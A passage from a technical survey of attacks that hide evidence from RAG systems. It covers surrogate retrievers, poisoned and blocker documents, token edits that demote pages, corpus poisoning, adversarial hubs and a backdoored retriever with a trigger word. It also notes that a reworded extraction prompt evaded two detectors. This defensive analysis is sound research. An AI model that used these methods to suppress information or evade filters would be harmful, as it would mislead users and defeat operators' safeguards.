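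The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a numerical reward. At each step, the program replaces one word in the planted document. The reward rises with the surrogate's relevance score and with how heavily the language model's answer relies on the document, and it falls sharply if the document's meaning changes too much. The answers used to calculate the reward come from the target's own language model, so the attacker needs to know which model that is and have access to it.

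Song and colleagues ran the attack with and without the second round of training. The table gives their results with Co-Condenser as the retriever, Llama-3-8B as the language model and one planted document per query.

| Measure | Factual questions, first round only | Both rounds | Controversial topics, first round only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the target's top three | 27% | 59% | 48% | 88% |
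| Planted document entered the top three | 30% | 65% | 36% | 79% |
| Answer changed as intended | 21% | 45% | 22% | 47% |

This is the clearest evidence that the attack works better when the surrogate matches the target retriever more closely. The whole gain came from retrieval, because once the planted document was in the top three results for a factual query, it changed the answer about 70% of the time with either surrogate. The planted documents also looked unremarkable, since the attack changed only 3% to 5% of their words.

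An improvement of this size from 20 samples is surprising. Song and colleagues don't say whether those samples were separate from the queries they tested the surrogate on, and any overlap would inflate the match. Overlap would matter less for the attack results, because an attacker can train on the queries they plan to target.

### What carries over to suppression

FlippedRAG and the attack in *The Silent Saboteur* both promote a chosen document to steer the answer. Neither was designed to suppress evidence, and neither study measured refusals.

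The retrieval half applies directly to blocker documents. The retriever scores a blocker the same way it scores propaganda, so a surrogate that helps propaganda into the top three should also help a blocker. The half that steers the answer does not carry over, because getting a model to express an opinion is a different task from getting it not to answer. Chen and colleagues count a change from a firm answer to a neutral one as a success, and this can resemble a soft failure, but their success rate combines these cases with complete reversals.

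FlippedRAG may also suppress evidence as a side effect. With Contriever, the promoted side's share of the top three passages rose by 37 percentage points, or about one passage. That passage must have replaced one that was neutral or took the other side.

Demotion needs the opposite calculation. Wu and colleagues promote a document d with edits p by minimising

$$\sum_{d'}\max\big(0,\;\beta-f_s(q,d+p)+f_s(q,d')\big)$$

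where $f_s$ is the surrogate's score, d′ runs over the other documents in the list, and β is a margin, often set to 1. The sum reaches zero when the edited document beats every competitor by at least β. Swapping the signs of the two scores gives a loss that reaches zero when the document trails every competitor by that margin:

$$\sum_{d'}\max\big(0,\;\beta+f_s(q,d+p)-f_s(q,d')\big)$$

Promoting and hiding a document are mathematically symmetrical, but hiding one gives the attacker less freedom. An attacker promoting a document can write all of it, while one hiding a document has to edit a text that already matches the query and may have to keep it readable. The surrogate must also be accurate near the top of the ranking, where a small error decides whether the user still gets the evidence. None of these four studies tested demotion. *Someone Hid It!* does, and it includes a theorem on when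 edits that demote a document transfer to an unseen retriever.

### Whether attackers need a surrogate

An attacker probably doesn't need a surrogate retriever to aim a blocker document at one known query. Shafran and colleagues copied the query into each blocker, without any model of the retriever, and over 97% of the blockers were retrieved.

Comparisons in the imitation studies support this. Chen and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG, which also copies the query, to change opinions. It raised the target opinion's share of the top three documents by 46 to 47 percentage points, compared with 37 for FlippedRAG. In tests by Song and colleagues, documents that named the target query and told the model what to output entered the top three 92% to 100% of the time, compared with 65% to 79% for documents optimised on the surrogate.

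The comparison between PoisonedRAG and FlippedRAG is less clear for the final answers. When the target opinion was against, PoisonedRAG shifted 67% of answers and FlippedRAG shifted 53%. When it was in favour, PoisonedRAG shifted 57%, but Chen and colleagues give FlippedRAG's rate as 63% in this comparison and 53% in two other places, for what appears to be the same experiment. If the lower figure is right, PoisonedRAG shifted more answers in both directions.

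A surrogate may be useful without being a close copy of its target. *IDEM*, a 2023 attack on search rankers, reports success with a surrogate trained on text from a different domain. This is consistent with the FlippedRAG results, where an untrained stand-in achieved much of the effect, but harder to reconcile with the large gains from closer imitation in *The Silent Saboteur*. The attacks differ in how much text they may change, and an attacker who can add a whole sentence has more room for error than one who can only replace a few words with synonyms.

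Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RIPRAG*, drop the imitation step entirely. They train a small language model to write poisoned documents, insert the documents into the target system, and ask the target question. The model's reward is

$$R=\lambda\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{similarity}}$$

where $r_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the system gives the attacker's false answer and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term combines the document's BM25 score for the query, which is capped, with a check that the document contains the false answer.

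Lv and colleagues describe this as learning only from the system's outputs, but the attacker calculates the second term, which turned out to be essential, without using the system. The table shows how often the attack produced the false answer with three planted documents and Qwen3-8B as the language model.

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72% | 82% | 78% |
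| Without feedback from the system | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| Without the similarity reward | 9% | 24% | 6% |

Early in training, almost every attack fails, so the system's feedback provides little to learn from. The BM25 score provides a useful signal at this stage, acting as a crude surrogate retriever that needs no training and no contact with the target. On HotpotQA, it was nearly sufficient by itself. Lv and colleagues also found that, after a long optimisation, the model had partly learned the simplest method, which is to copy the target question into its documents.

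The best argument for using a surrogate is that the planted documents are harder to spot. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a spam detector flagged 98% of PoisonedRAG's documents, 25% of FlippedRAG's and 7% of untouched ones. In a study by Song and colleagues, human judges rated the naturalness of the study's own planted documents between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, and that of documents with explicit instructions below 2. These ratings cover only 66 cases in which every attack had succeeded, but the gap is too large to be chance. An operator who filters out documents containing whole queries would push attackers towards surrogates, and would also lose some genuine pages that repeat a question as a heading.

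Copying the query also held up at least as well as FlippedRAG's method when Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each query without its original words. The success rate fell from 57% to 43% for PoisonedRAG, which copies the query, and from 63% to 40% for FlippedRAG. These results don't settle whether copying would work as well for blockers that cover a whole topic, like those in *Phantom* and *BadRAG*, because the attacker has no single query to copy.

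Surrogates seem most useful for demoting documents. Adding words from the query makes a document easier to find, but there is no equally simple way to make it harder to find while keeping it readable.

### Where imitation should fail

To train a surrogate retriever, an attacker needs examples of what the target system retrieves. If the system neither lists its sources nor repeats its passages on request, the attacker has nothing to train on and must use an off-the-shelf model. Requests for passages are hard to block, however. Chen and colleagues tested their instruction to repeat passages against two detectors. GPT-4 caught 90% of attempts, and the commercial filter Lakera Guard caught 100%. Rewording the instruction cut those rates to 10% and zero. These detectors date from 2025 or earlier, and a system designed to keep its passages secret, for example by checking replies for copied text,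 could do better.

**Hybrid retrieval and reranking.** A single embedding model seems to be a poor surrogate for a pipeline that combines several models. Lv and colleagues tested this with a version of PoisonedRAG that optimised its text on Contriever, against a target that used two other embedding models, rank fusion and a reranker. The optimised text did worse than a plain copy of the query in 10 of 12 comparisons.

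The mismatch between retrievers can't be the whole explanation. Lv and colleagues also ran the comparison on a simpler system that did use Contriever followed by a reranker, and the optimised text did worse in 17 of 24 cases. They point out that optimising text with gradients often damages its grammar and meaning, which may make a language model less likely to rely on it. The reranker may also have ranked the damaged text lower.

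Song and colleagues had better results with a surrogate trained on the pipeline's final output. Their attack succeeded on more than 40% of queries whether the target combined BM25 with dense retrieval or reranked BM25's results, compared with 45% on the simple system. The test used only 50 queries, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. The two studies used different attacks and can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that training on the final output matters more than copying the pipeline's structure. A surrogate trained this way can learn the effects of a reranker even if the attacker doesn't know the pipeline has one.

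**Rate limits.** At 100 queries a day, collecting 6,837 examples would take more than two months, and collecting 500 would take five days. Song and colleagues suggest that attackers with little access could have a language model invent the training pairs. They also argue that an attacker who already has a good general retriever needs only a few samples from the target. If so, rate limits would hardly slow these attackers down. Rate limits would hinder RIPRAG more, because it needs hundreds to thousands of cycles, each requiring a new document and a query. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits or monitoring could make it impractical. None of these studies tested an attack under a realistic limit.

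A surrogate remains useful when new documents are added to the collection, because it copies how the retriever scores text rather than the collection's contents. New documents do raise the score that a planted document needs to reach the top-k. When Chen and colleagues enlarged a collection from 2,000 to 100,000 documents, their attack became only slightly less effective. Replacing the embedding model should weaken the attack more, since every score changes and the attacker has to collect new examples. None of the studies measured how well an old surrogate works after such a change.

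## Hiding a document by editing it

Demotion means lowering a document's retrieval score so that it drops out of the top-k. By contrast, a blocker document reaches the model alongside the evidence, and the model fails to use the evidence. After a successful demotion, the model receives neither the evidence nor any hostile text, so it is right if it replies that the context doesn't contain the answer.

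The attacker has to be able to edit the document that holds the fact, which wikis and discussion threads often allow. Demoting a document this way might hide it from many queries, whereas a blocker usually works for only one. However, if three pages report the Lindenhof's failed fire inspection, the attacker has to edit all three, while one blocker can suppress several documents.

Abdelnabi and Fritz had already demoted evidence by replacing characters in it with look-alikes. Other researchers have asked how small the edit can be and how little the attacker needs to know. This is still a minor topic. *Led to Mislead* (2026), for example, divides attacks on retrieval into those that degrade the whole system and those that promote a chosen document, with no category for hiding one.

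### Two attacks on search rankers

In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) replaced one, three or five words in relevant passages. Their attacker knew the query and could see the ranker's score for any version of a passage, but not the ranker's parameters. They used an evolutionary search to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. They attacked three neural rankers of the time, each ranking 50 passages per query.

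On MS-MARCO, changing one word lowered 89% of the relevant passages by at least five places with the ranker KNRM, 87% with Duet and 11% with DRMM. Replacing a random word with its nearest neighbour in meaning did so in at most 2% of cases. With KNRM, passages fell behind an average of 11.5 irrelevant ones after one change and 21.4 after five. The attack didn't depend on removing words that the passage shares with the query. When Raval and Verma penalised changes to those words, the success rates were still 89% with KNRM and 81% with Duet.

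Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, gave their attacker white-box access to a ranker built on BERT, an early transformer language model. The attacker used gradients to choose tokens to add to the start of a document. Three tokens sent high-ranking passages from one test set to between 94th and 100th place out of 100. On a set of longer web pages, five tokens moved a document about 80% of the way to the bottom.

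Some tokens recurred in attacks on unrelated queries. When Wang and colleagues added the five that recurred most often to every top-ranked web page, the pages fell by 83 places on average. White-box attackers could therefore demote a page without tailoring the edit to a particular query. Wang and colleagues could not explain the effect, since the tokens were neither common in the collection nor closely tied to relevance.

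These rankers process the query and the document together. With a dense retriever, an edit that moves the document's stored vector affects every later search, but it must move the vector far enough to lower the document's rank for a query the attacker may never see.

### An attacker who knows only the document

*Someone Hid It!*, by Li and colleagues (a different group from the developers of TabooRAG), addresses that harder problem. The attacker can read a page and append a few tokens to it, as a Wikipedia contributor or forum user could. The attacker doesn't know the query, the retriever or the other documents in the collection, and can't test the edit on the target system.

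If d′ is the edited document and f the target retriever's embedding function, the attacker wants d′ to miss the top-k for a query q. Without the rest of the collection, the attacker can't calculate a rank, so Li and colleagues aim for a low similarity between d′ and q instead. To deal with the unknown query, they consider the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all texts on the document's topic and minimise the highest similarity with any of them. They calculate it with a surrogate model g:

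$$\min_{d'}\;\max_{X\in\mathcal{X}}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(g(d'),\,g(X)\big)$$

The inner maximization finds the text on the topic closest to the document, and the outer minimization edits the document to move it away from that text. If the closest text is far away, any query on the topic is at least as far away, provided the target retriever measures distance in much the same way as the surrogate.

Nobody can list every text on a topic, so the attack approximates the maximum with a handful of simulated queries:

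1. A language model writes varied queries that the document could answer. Some describe a practical problem, for example, and others share its meaning but few of its words.
2. The attacker appends placeholder tokens to the document.
3. A gradient-guided search changes the placeholders to reduce the document's similarity to the closest simulated query.
4. A second search changes the simulated queries to bring them closer to the edited document.
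5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, then keeps the appended tokens and discards the queries.

The fourth step stops the attacker from evading only the queries that the language model happened to write. But because the search may change any token in a simulated query, the query can drift off topic, and Li and colleagues suspect that this sometimes weakened the attack. Ten simulated queries worked better than five, but 15 sometimes worked less well than ten. With ten appended tokens and 20 rounds, the attack took about 23 seconds per document.

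### Comparing words instead of whole texts

The surrogate is Qwen1.5-4B, an open language model that Li and colleagues use unmodified, without the imitation training described in the previous section. A language model looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through many layers, which combine them according to context. A retriever normally uses the output of the last layer, but Li and colleagues found that the attack works better with the word embeddings, the vectors before the first layer. The attack scores two texts by comparing every token in one with every token in the other and averaging the similarities.

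This average has a consequence that they don't discuss. If t is the appended text, |d| and |t| are the lengths in tokens, and $\tilde s$ is the average similarity, then

$$\tilde s(d\oplus t,\,X)=\frac{|d|\,\tilde s(d,X)+|t|\,\tilde s(t,X)}{|d|+|t|}$$

For a given query, the attacker can change only $\tilde s(t,X)$. The attacker therefore searches for tokens whose vectors are unlike those of the query's words, and the document affects this search only through the simulated queries generated from it. Suppose a document of 110 tokens has an average similarity of 0.12 to a query. Adding ten tokens with a similarity of zero would lower the average to (110 × 0.12) / 120 = 0.11. Any larger effect must come from how the target's later layers respond to the added tokens, which the surrogate's word embeddings can't predict.

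The ablations support this explanation of the effect, at least on Qwen1.5-7B, the most affected target. The figures are averages over the four question sets described below.

| Version of the attack | Recall@25 on Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.358 |
| Last layer, fixed simulated queries | 0.341 |
| Last layer, alternating search | 0.342 |
| Word embeddings, alternating search | 0.285 |

On this model, the alternating search added nothing until Li and colleagues switched to word embeddings, although they credit the search with most of the effect. On the two other retrievers in the ablation, the alternating search helped slightly more than the word embeddings, but both gains were small. They did not test word embeddings with fixed queries, which would show whether the alternating search is needed.

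### The transfer theorem

To argue that tokens found on one model should work on another, Li and colleagues define what a good retriever does. A retriever is ε-precise on a topic to the extent that texts on the topic are more similar to each other than to outside texts, by a margin of at least ε. More exactly, $p_\epsilon$ is the share of outside texts X′ for which

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(X_i),f(X_j)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{sim}\big(f(X_k),f(X')\big)+\epsilon$$

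holds for any texts $X_i$, $X_j$ and $X_k$ on the topic. This is a strict test, since even the least similar pair within the topic has to beat the closest match between the topic and the outside text.

Suppose the least similar pair of texts about hotel inspections scores 0.60, and three outside texts score at most 0.58, 0.45 and 0.30 against any text on the topic. With no margin, the limit is 0.60 and all three pass, so $p_0$ is 100%. With a margin of 0.1, the limit is 0.50 and two pass. With a margin of 0.2, the limit is 0.40 and only one passes.

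The theorem applies to a document edited so that the surrogate scores it as less similar to every text on the topic than any two of those texts are to each other. It implies that the document is now outside the topic, so with probability $p_\epsilon$ the target retriever should also score it as less similar to the query than any two texts on the topic are to each other. According to Li and colleagues, the attack should transfer better to better retrievers, because they give texts outside the topic a low similarity to texts within it.

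The first assumption is that texts on one topic cluster together. Li and colleagues tested this by having a language model write ten documents on each of 24 topics. On Qwen1.5-7B, 21 topics had a $p_0$ of at least 84%. Politics was much less tidy:

| Topic | Qwen1.5-7B | EmbeddingGemma | Jina v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| American politics | 22.2% | 88.3% | 0% |
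| European politics | 76.5% | 0% | 100% |

A topic can thus form a tight cluster on one retriever and no cluster on another, which is a problem for a theorem about transfer. Political pages are also an obvious target for someone who wants to hide information. Documents that a language model writes from only a topic label are probably more alike than pages written by many people for different purposes.

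The second assumption, that a text that leaves the cluster on one model also leaves it on another, is even weaker. A page about fire inspections with ten stray tokens at the end is still about fire inspections. The surrogate may give it an odd vector, but a really precise retriever should keep it with its topic, so a better target would resist the attack. The theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because its proof treats a low score on the surrogate as a change of topic, and a specially optimised text as a typical outside text.

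Li and colleagues tested the transfer from surrogate to target on their attacked documents, using a relaxed condition in which the "topic" contained only the document and its real query. Among the cases that met the condition on the surrogate, similarity on the target fell or stayed level in 59% to 80%, depending on the question set, and rose in the rest. It fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.9% to 7.6% of the cases. The direction of the change therefore often carries over, but large drops are rare. The word-embedding version also doesn't compare whole-text vectors on the surrogate, so the theorem is better read as motivation for the attack than as a guarantee.

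### Results on seven retrievers

The experiments used the economics, psychology, biology and robotics subsets of *BRIGHT* (2024), a retrieval benchmark in which matching questions to the right documents takes some reasoning. Each subset has 101 to 103 questions and a collection of about 50,000 to 62,000 documents. The questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the relevant passages come from web pages linked in good answers (*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, 2026).

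Li and colleagues appended ten tokens to every relevant document and measured how many the retrievers still found. The table gives the share in the top 50, averaged over the four subsets.

| Retriever | Recall@50 before | Recall@50 after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.442 | 0.375 | −15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.396 | 0.354 | −11% |
| Jina v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | −6% |
| SFR-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | −5% |
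| EmbeddingGemma | 0.419 | 0.399 | −5% |
| Granite R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | −3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | −1% |

Qwen1.5-7B was affected most, possibly because it belongs to the same model family as the surrogate. Its average Recall@25 fell from 0.358 to 0.285, a relative drop of 20%. The drop was largest in robotics (from 0.245 to 0.152, or 38%) and smallest in biology (from 0.469 to 0.417, or 11%). Li and colleagues used only one surrogate; a second from another family would show how much the shared family contributed to the drop.

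The attack had almost no effect on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, although the same developer made it. Li and colleagues suggest that its training may have included protection against injected text, but they offer no direct evidence. Chen and colleagues, who tried to promote documents, also found a Qwen3 embedding model the hardest to manipulate. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so testing all three would show whether the whole series is resistant.

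Better retrievers tended to lose more, as the theorem predicts, though E5-Mistral-7B lost more than three retrievers that were better to begin with. The comparison covers only seven retrievers, one of them related to the surrogate, so the pattern could easily have another cause.

Li and colleagues compared their method with three older attacks and gave each of those the real query. On Qwen1.5-7B, a gradient search on the surrogate lowered Recall@25 only to 0.342, and a version of PRADA, the synonym attack by Wu and colleagues, lowered it to 0.329. In the third attack, adapted from PoisonedRAG, a language model was instructed to write tokens that would make the document rank lower, but they raised Recall@25 to 0.397. This is probably because language models write text related to what they have just read, and related words make a document easier to find.

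A comparison with ten random tokens is missing, although both earlier ranker studies included a random baseline. Since the word-embedding search mostly looks for tokens unlike the query's words, random off-topic tokens might have some of the same effect. The comparison would also help test Li and colleagues' suggestion that harmless edits, such as formatting changes, can hide documents by accident.

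### Where the tokens go and how many there are

On EmbeddingGemma, the tokens worked much better at the beginning or end of the document than in the middle. Wang and colleagues also found that the start of a document was the most sensitive place. An attack that adds tokens to the end of a discussion page would therefore weaken as new comments pushed them toward the middle.

Long pages are also harder to hide, because the operator splits them into passages and tokens added at the end of a page change only the last one. If the inspection result is in the third paragraph of a long article, the passage that contains it keeps its old vector. The experiments avoided this problem because the documents were mostly short passages already (84 to 121 tokens on average, assuming the reported lengths count tokens), and the attacker edited each relevant one directly. A real attacker would have to place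 the tokens near the fact, and so would have to guess where the operator splits the page.

Adding more tokens made little difference for Li and colleagues. In the white-box attack by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, one token moved long web pages about 46% of the way down the list, and seven moved them more than 90%. The obstacle for Li and colleagues seems to be the mismatch between surrogate and target, which a larger edit doesn't remove.

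### Can an attacker hide a chosen document?

On Qwen1.5-7B, roughly one in five of the relevant documents in the top 25 dropped out. This is a net figure, since some edited documents may have risen. For the top 50, the loss was about one in seven, and on the other six retrievers it ranged from about one in nine to one in eighty. Someone who needs to hide one particular page would therefore usually fail, and would not know it without access to the target. Someone who wants to make many pages somewhat harder to find has better odds, because each edit takes only seconds of computing.

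The benchmark probably makes hiding a document look easier than it would be for a simple factual question. When *BRIGHT* came out, the best retriever scored only 24.3 out of 100 on NDCG@10. Even before the attack, Qwen1.5-7B left nearly two thirds of the relevant documents out of its top 25. Many of those it found were presumably close to the cut-off, where a slight fall in similarity is enough to remove them. A page that answers a question in nearly the same words, like the inspection report in the hotel example, tends to score further above the cut-off.

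Two features of the test could instead understate the effect of an edit. Li and colleagues edited all the relevant documents at once, four to eight per question on average, so each edited document faced fewer strong competitors than if it had been edited alone. They also measured only the top 25 and top 50. Those cut-offs suit a system that passes a large pool to a reranker, but many RAG systems give the model about five documents, so a page in fourth place needs to fall only two places to be left out. The effect on the top five could be larger or smaller than the published figures, which are not enough to calculate it.

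Li and colleagues also never connected the retrievers to a language model, so the experiments don't show how often a lost document led to a lost answer. With several relevant documents per question, losing one may not affect the answer. The results support the claim that ten tokens chosen without any knowledge of the target can make documents harder to find on most of the retrievers tested, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Neither a reranker nor a perplexity filter reliably undid the damage.

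An attacker who could query the target would be much more likely to succeed, because they could check whether the page still appears and, if it did, try another set of tokens. Each attempt takes only 23 seconds, so the main limit would be how often the operator re-indexes the page. Li and colleagues kept the first result for each document and did not measure the effect of repeated attempts.

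## Crowding out evidence and corrupting the retriever

An attacker who can't edit the page that holds a fact may still push it out of the top-k by adding documents that score higher, which is called displacement. If the attacker can't add documents either, they might still be able to supply the retriever. Both methods, like a successful demotion, keep the evidence from reaching the model.

### Filling the top-k

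Suppose a system retrieves the five highest-ranked documents for a query, and the three relevant documents rank first, third and seventh. The model never receives the seventh. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds documents that outscore all three.

| Documents added | New ranks of the relevant documents | Relevant documents the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 7 | 2 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2 |
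| 3 | 4, 6, 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 6, 8, 12 | 0 |

The first added document removes only the irrelevant text in fifth place. In general, it takes k − r + 1 higher-scoring documents to remove a document at rank r, so the best-ranked piece of evidence determines how many the attacker needs. Each of these must outscore the evidence it is meant to remove, so ten documents that score between the first and third results would remove the third but never the first.

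A blocker document, by contrast, needs only one place in the top five. If the system retrieved 20 documents, the attacker might need 20 to displace all the evidence but only one to block it. Displacement takes fewer documents when the evidence barely makes the top-k, or when an answer needs several facts. If the first and third documents each held half the answer, three added documents would be enough to push the third out of the top five. Displacement also works on a model that ignores planted instructions, because the added documents only have to outrank the evidence.

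Evidence can be pushed out of the top results without an attacker. *Financial Evidence Crowding* (2026) checked an index of financial documents with no planted distractors. The evidence ranked in the top ten for 240 of 571 questions and between 11th and 100th for another 184. The study attributes 80 of those 184 cases to crowding by other passages. An operator who finds the right document in 12th place therefore can't conclude that an attacker pushed it down.

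### One text for many queries

To displace the evidence for one known query, an attacker can copy the query into several documents. A subject that people ask about in many ways calls for texts that score highly for queries the attacker has never seen. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, call this corpus poisoning. If the retriever uses the dot product, a document's average score over n sample queries is

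$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\cdot d=\bar q\cdot d,\qquad \bar q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

The attacker therefore needs a text whose vector points in the same direction as the average query, $\bar q$. In the hotel example, the query had the vector (3, 4) and the inspection report had (4, 3). Suppose a second query about the inspection also has the vector (4, 3). The average of the two queries is (3.5, 3.5), and a text with that vector has a cosine of 0.99 with both. It outranks the report for the first query, where the report's cosine is 0.96, but not for the second, where the report's cosine is 1.00. With k = 2, the report stays in the results for both queries.

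Zhong and colleagues had white-box access to the retriever. They started with a passage from the collection and repeatedly replaced its tokens, using gradients to choose the replacements. To produce several passages, they grouped similar sample queries and optimised one passage for each group. The table shows how many unseen Natural Questions queries had at least one planted passage in their top 20 results.

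| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS-MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, the attack reached at least half the queries on every dense retriever tested at that size. Contriever, which many of the blocker experiments used, is an outlier.

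The passages still worked when the subject changed, but rarely when the retriever did. Passages tuned on Contriever with Natural Questions were retrieved for 94.1% of queries in a separate finance collection. Similar retrievers returned them for fewer than 0.5% of queries, and BM25 and retrievers from other model families never did. An attacker would therefore gain little from using this method on a surrogate retriever. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) later proposed a black-box method for the same task.

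Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out that the earlier method optimises tokens, but a real attacker can submit only text, which the retriever may split into different tokens. Their attack, GASLITE, discards candidates whose tokens would change when the retriever splits the text again. It also replaces several tokens per step and averages gradients over slightly different versions of the text.

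They tested nine retrievers on MS-MARCO and counted a query as reached only if one of the attacker's passages appeared in its top ten results. In the main test, the attacker had a sample of half the queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter, and tried to reach the rest. Averaged over eight subjects, ten passages reached more than half of the remaining queries on six of the nine retrievers. Reaching queries across all subjects was much harder. With most retrievers, 100 passages reached 5% to 20% of them, and a single passage reached none. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to suppress information about one company, because queries about that company have similar vectors.

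Retrievers that use the dot product were easier to attack than those that use cosine similarity, because the attacker's search could find texts with unusually long vectors. Among cosine retrievers, those that give even unrelated texts similar vectors seemed more vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif present both as correlations, not causes.

A hub is a vector that lies close to unusually many others. Hubs occur naturally in large collections, but Zhang, Suya and colleagues made them deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) by slightly altering images and audio clips. One altered image, tuned on 100 captions, ranked first for over 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

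Text collections are probably less exposed to such extreme hubs. With the model in that test, captions and their correct images had an average similarity of only 0.311, so an image with an average similarity of 0.392 to all the captions could beat most correct matches. Items of the same type usually match more closely, and when the queries were also images, the hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of them.

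### How much evidence disappears

Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever one planted passage became visible, as did Ben-Tov and Sharif in their main tests. This does not show whether relevant documents disappeared. The hub experiment measured that for text queries over images, and the table shows how often the correct image remained among the top results.

| Results returned | Without the hub | With one hub |
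|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| 10 | 81.0% | 79.8% |

A hub ranked first moves every other result down one place. This ruins a system that returns one result but barely affects one that returns ten, even though the hub appeared in the top ten for 99% of queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif came close to measuring displacement in text when they promoted an invented phone brand against real ones. Ten optimised passages brought the brand into the top ten for 76.2% of unseen queries. The iPhone's visibility fell from 77.5% to 75.0% and the Pixel's from 68.8% to 65.0%, while the Galaxy's stayed at 82.5%. The percentages imply a test set of 80 queries, so the iPhone disappeared from two and the Pixel from three. But a brand counted as visible if any passage in the top ten mentioned it, so it could have lost several passages without its visibility changing.

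Ten planted passages don't usually take ten places in the results for a single query, because the attacker tunes each one to a different group of queries. The attacker would need roughly five passages per group, or 50 in total, to fill the top five for every group. Contriever might be an exception, because if one passage reaches most queries, five variants of it might fill the top five unless the operator removes near-duplicates. Neither study tested this.

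It would usually be easier to get one passage retrieved widely and add text that jams the model, as *Phantom* and *BadRAG* do. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* provides some support, since injected instructions tended to work better where corpus poisoning succeeded more often.

### A retriever with a hidden preference

Operators often download a retriever because training one is expensive. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, describe an attacker who publishes a retriever with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the question activates. The operator installs it and indexes a clean collection. The attacker does not need write access to that collection.

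The target is a search agent, a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. In round $t$, the retriever receives the user's original question joined to the agent's latest query. Xu and colleagues call this combined input $x_t$, or $x_t^{\delta}$ when the question contains the trigger. A trigger in the question therefore reaches the retriever in every round.

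To train the suppression backdoor, they take the passages that the original retriever scores lowest for $x_t$, exclude any that support the answer, and choose one, $b_t$. They then train the new retriever to prefer it:

$$L_{\text{suppress}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{e^{s(x_t^{\delta},\,b_t)/\tau}}{\sum_{d\in C_t}e^{s(x_t^{\delta},\,d)/\tau}}$$

Here s is the retriever's score, $C_t$ is the set of candidate passages, T is the number of rounds, and τ is a constant that controls how much differences in score affect the loss. This is the same contrastive loss that attackers use to train surrogates, except that the "preferred" passage is irrelevant.

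To preserve normal behaviour, Xu and colleagues add the ordinary training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda L_{\text{suppress}}$$

where λ sets the strength of the attack. They used 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, and trained a separate retriever for each of three triggers: a common noun, a common question word and a pair of symbols.

They tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer when the trigger was the noun. The other triggers gave similar results.

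| Question set and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 43.4% | 42.5% | 18.3% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 39.6% | 39.5% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 65.0% | 64.7% | 41.3% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 62.9% | 62.4% | 41.2% |

Without a trigger, accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the original, so an operator testing the retriever on ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. Xu and colleagues also describe a short extra round of training that makes the backdoor harder to detect without disabling it.

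Inserting a stray word might lower accuracy even with a clean retriever, and the table has no control for that. A second test controls for this by using unmodified questions that already contained the noun. When the backdoored retriever replaced the original, exact matches with E5 fell from 43% to 12% on HotpotQA and from 78% to 62% on TriviaQA.

That test is also closer to real suppression, where the trigger has to appear in questions that other people write. A pair of symbols is little use unless the attacker can alter what users type. The noun occurs naturally in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and would affect all of them, whatever their subject. The name of a company or person would be a more precise trigger. Xu and colleagues didn't test one, but nothing in the training procedure seems to rule it out.

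They report how many answers the agent got right, but not how many supporting documents the retriever still found, so the evidence for suppression is indirect. Accuracy can also drop when an attack fills only one of the three places in each search round. In another experiment, they trained the retriever to return an existing article about Pavia Cathedral whenever the trigger appeared, and the article ranked first in over 99.7% of rounds. Exact matches on HotpotQA with E5 fell from 44.6% without the trigger to 19.2% with it, about as low as in the suppression attack.

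If the article had only moved everything else down one place, much of the evidence should have remained in the results. Perhaps the training also changed the order of the other documents. The agent may also have taken answers from the article, since some of the published wrong answers, such as "Leonardo da Vinci", are names that appear in it. Counting the supporting documents would show how much each explanation contributed.

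### Whether searching again helps

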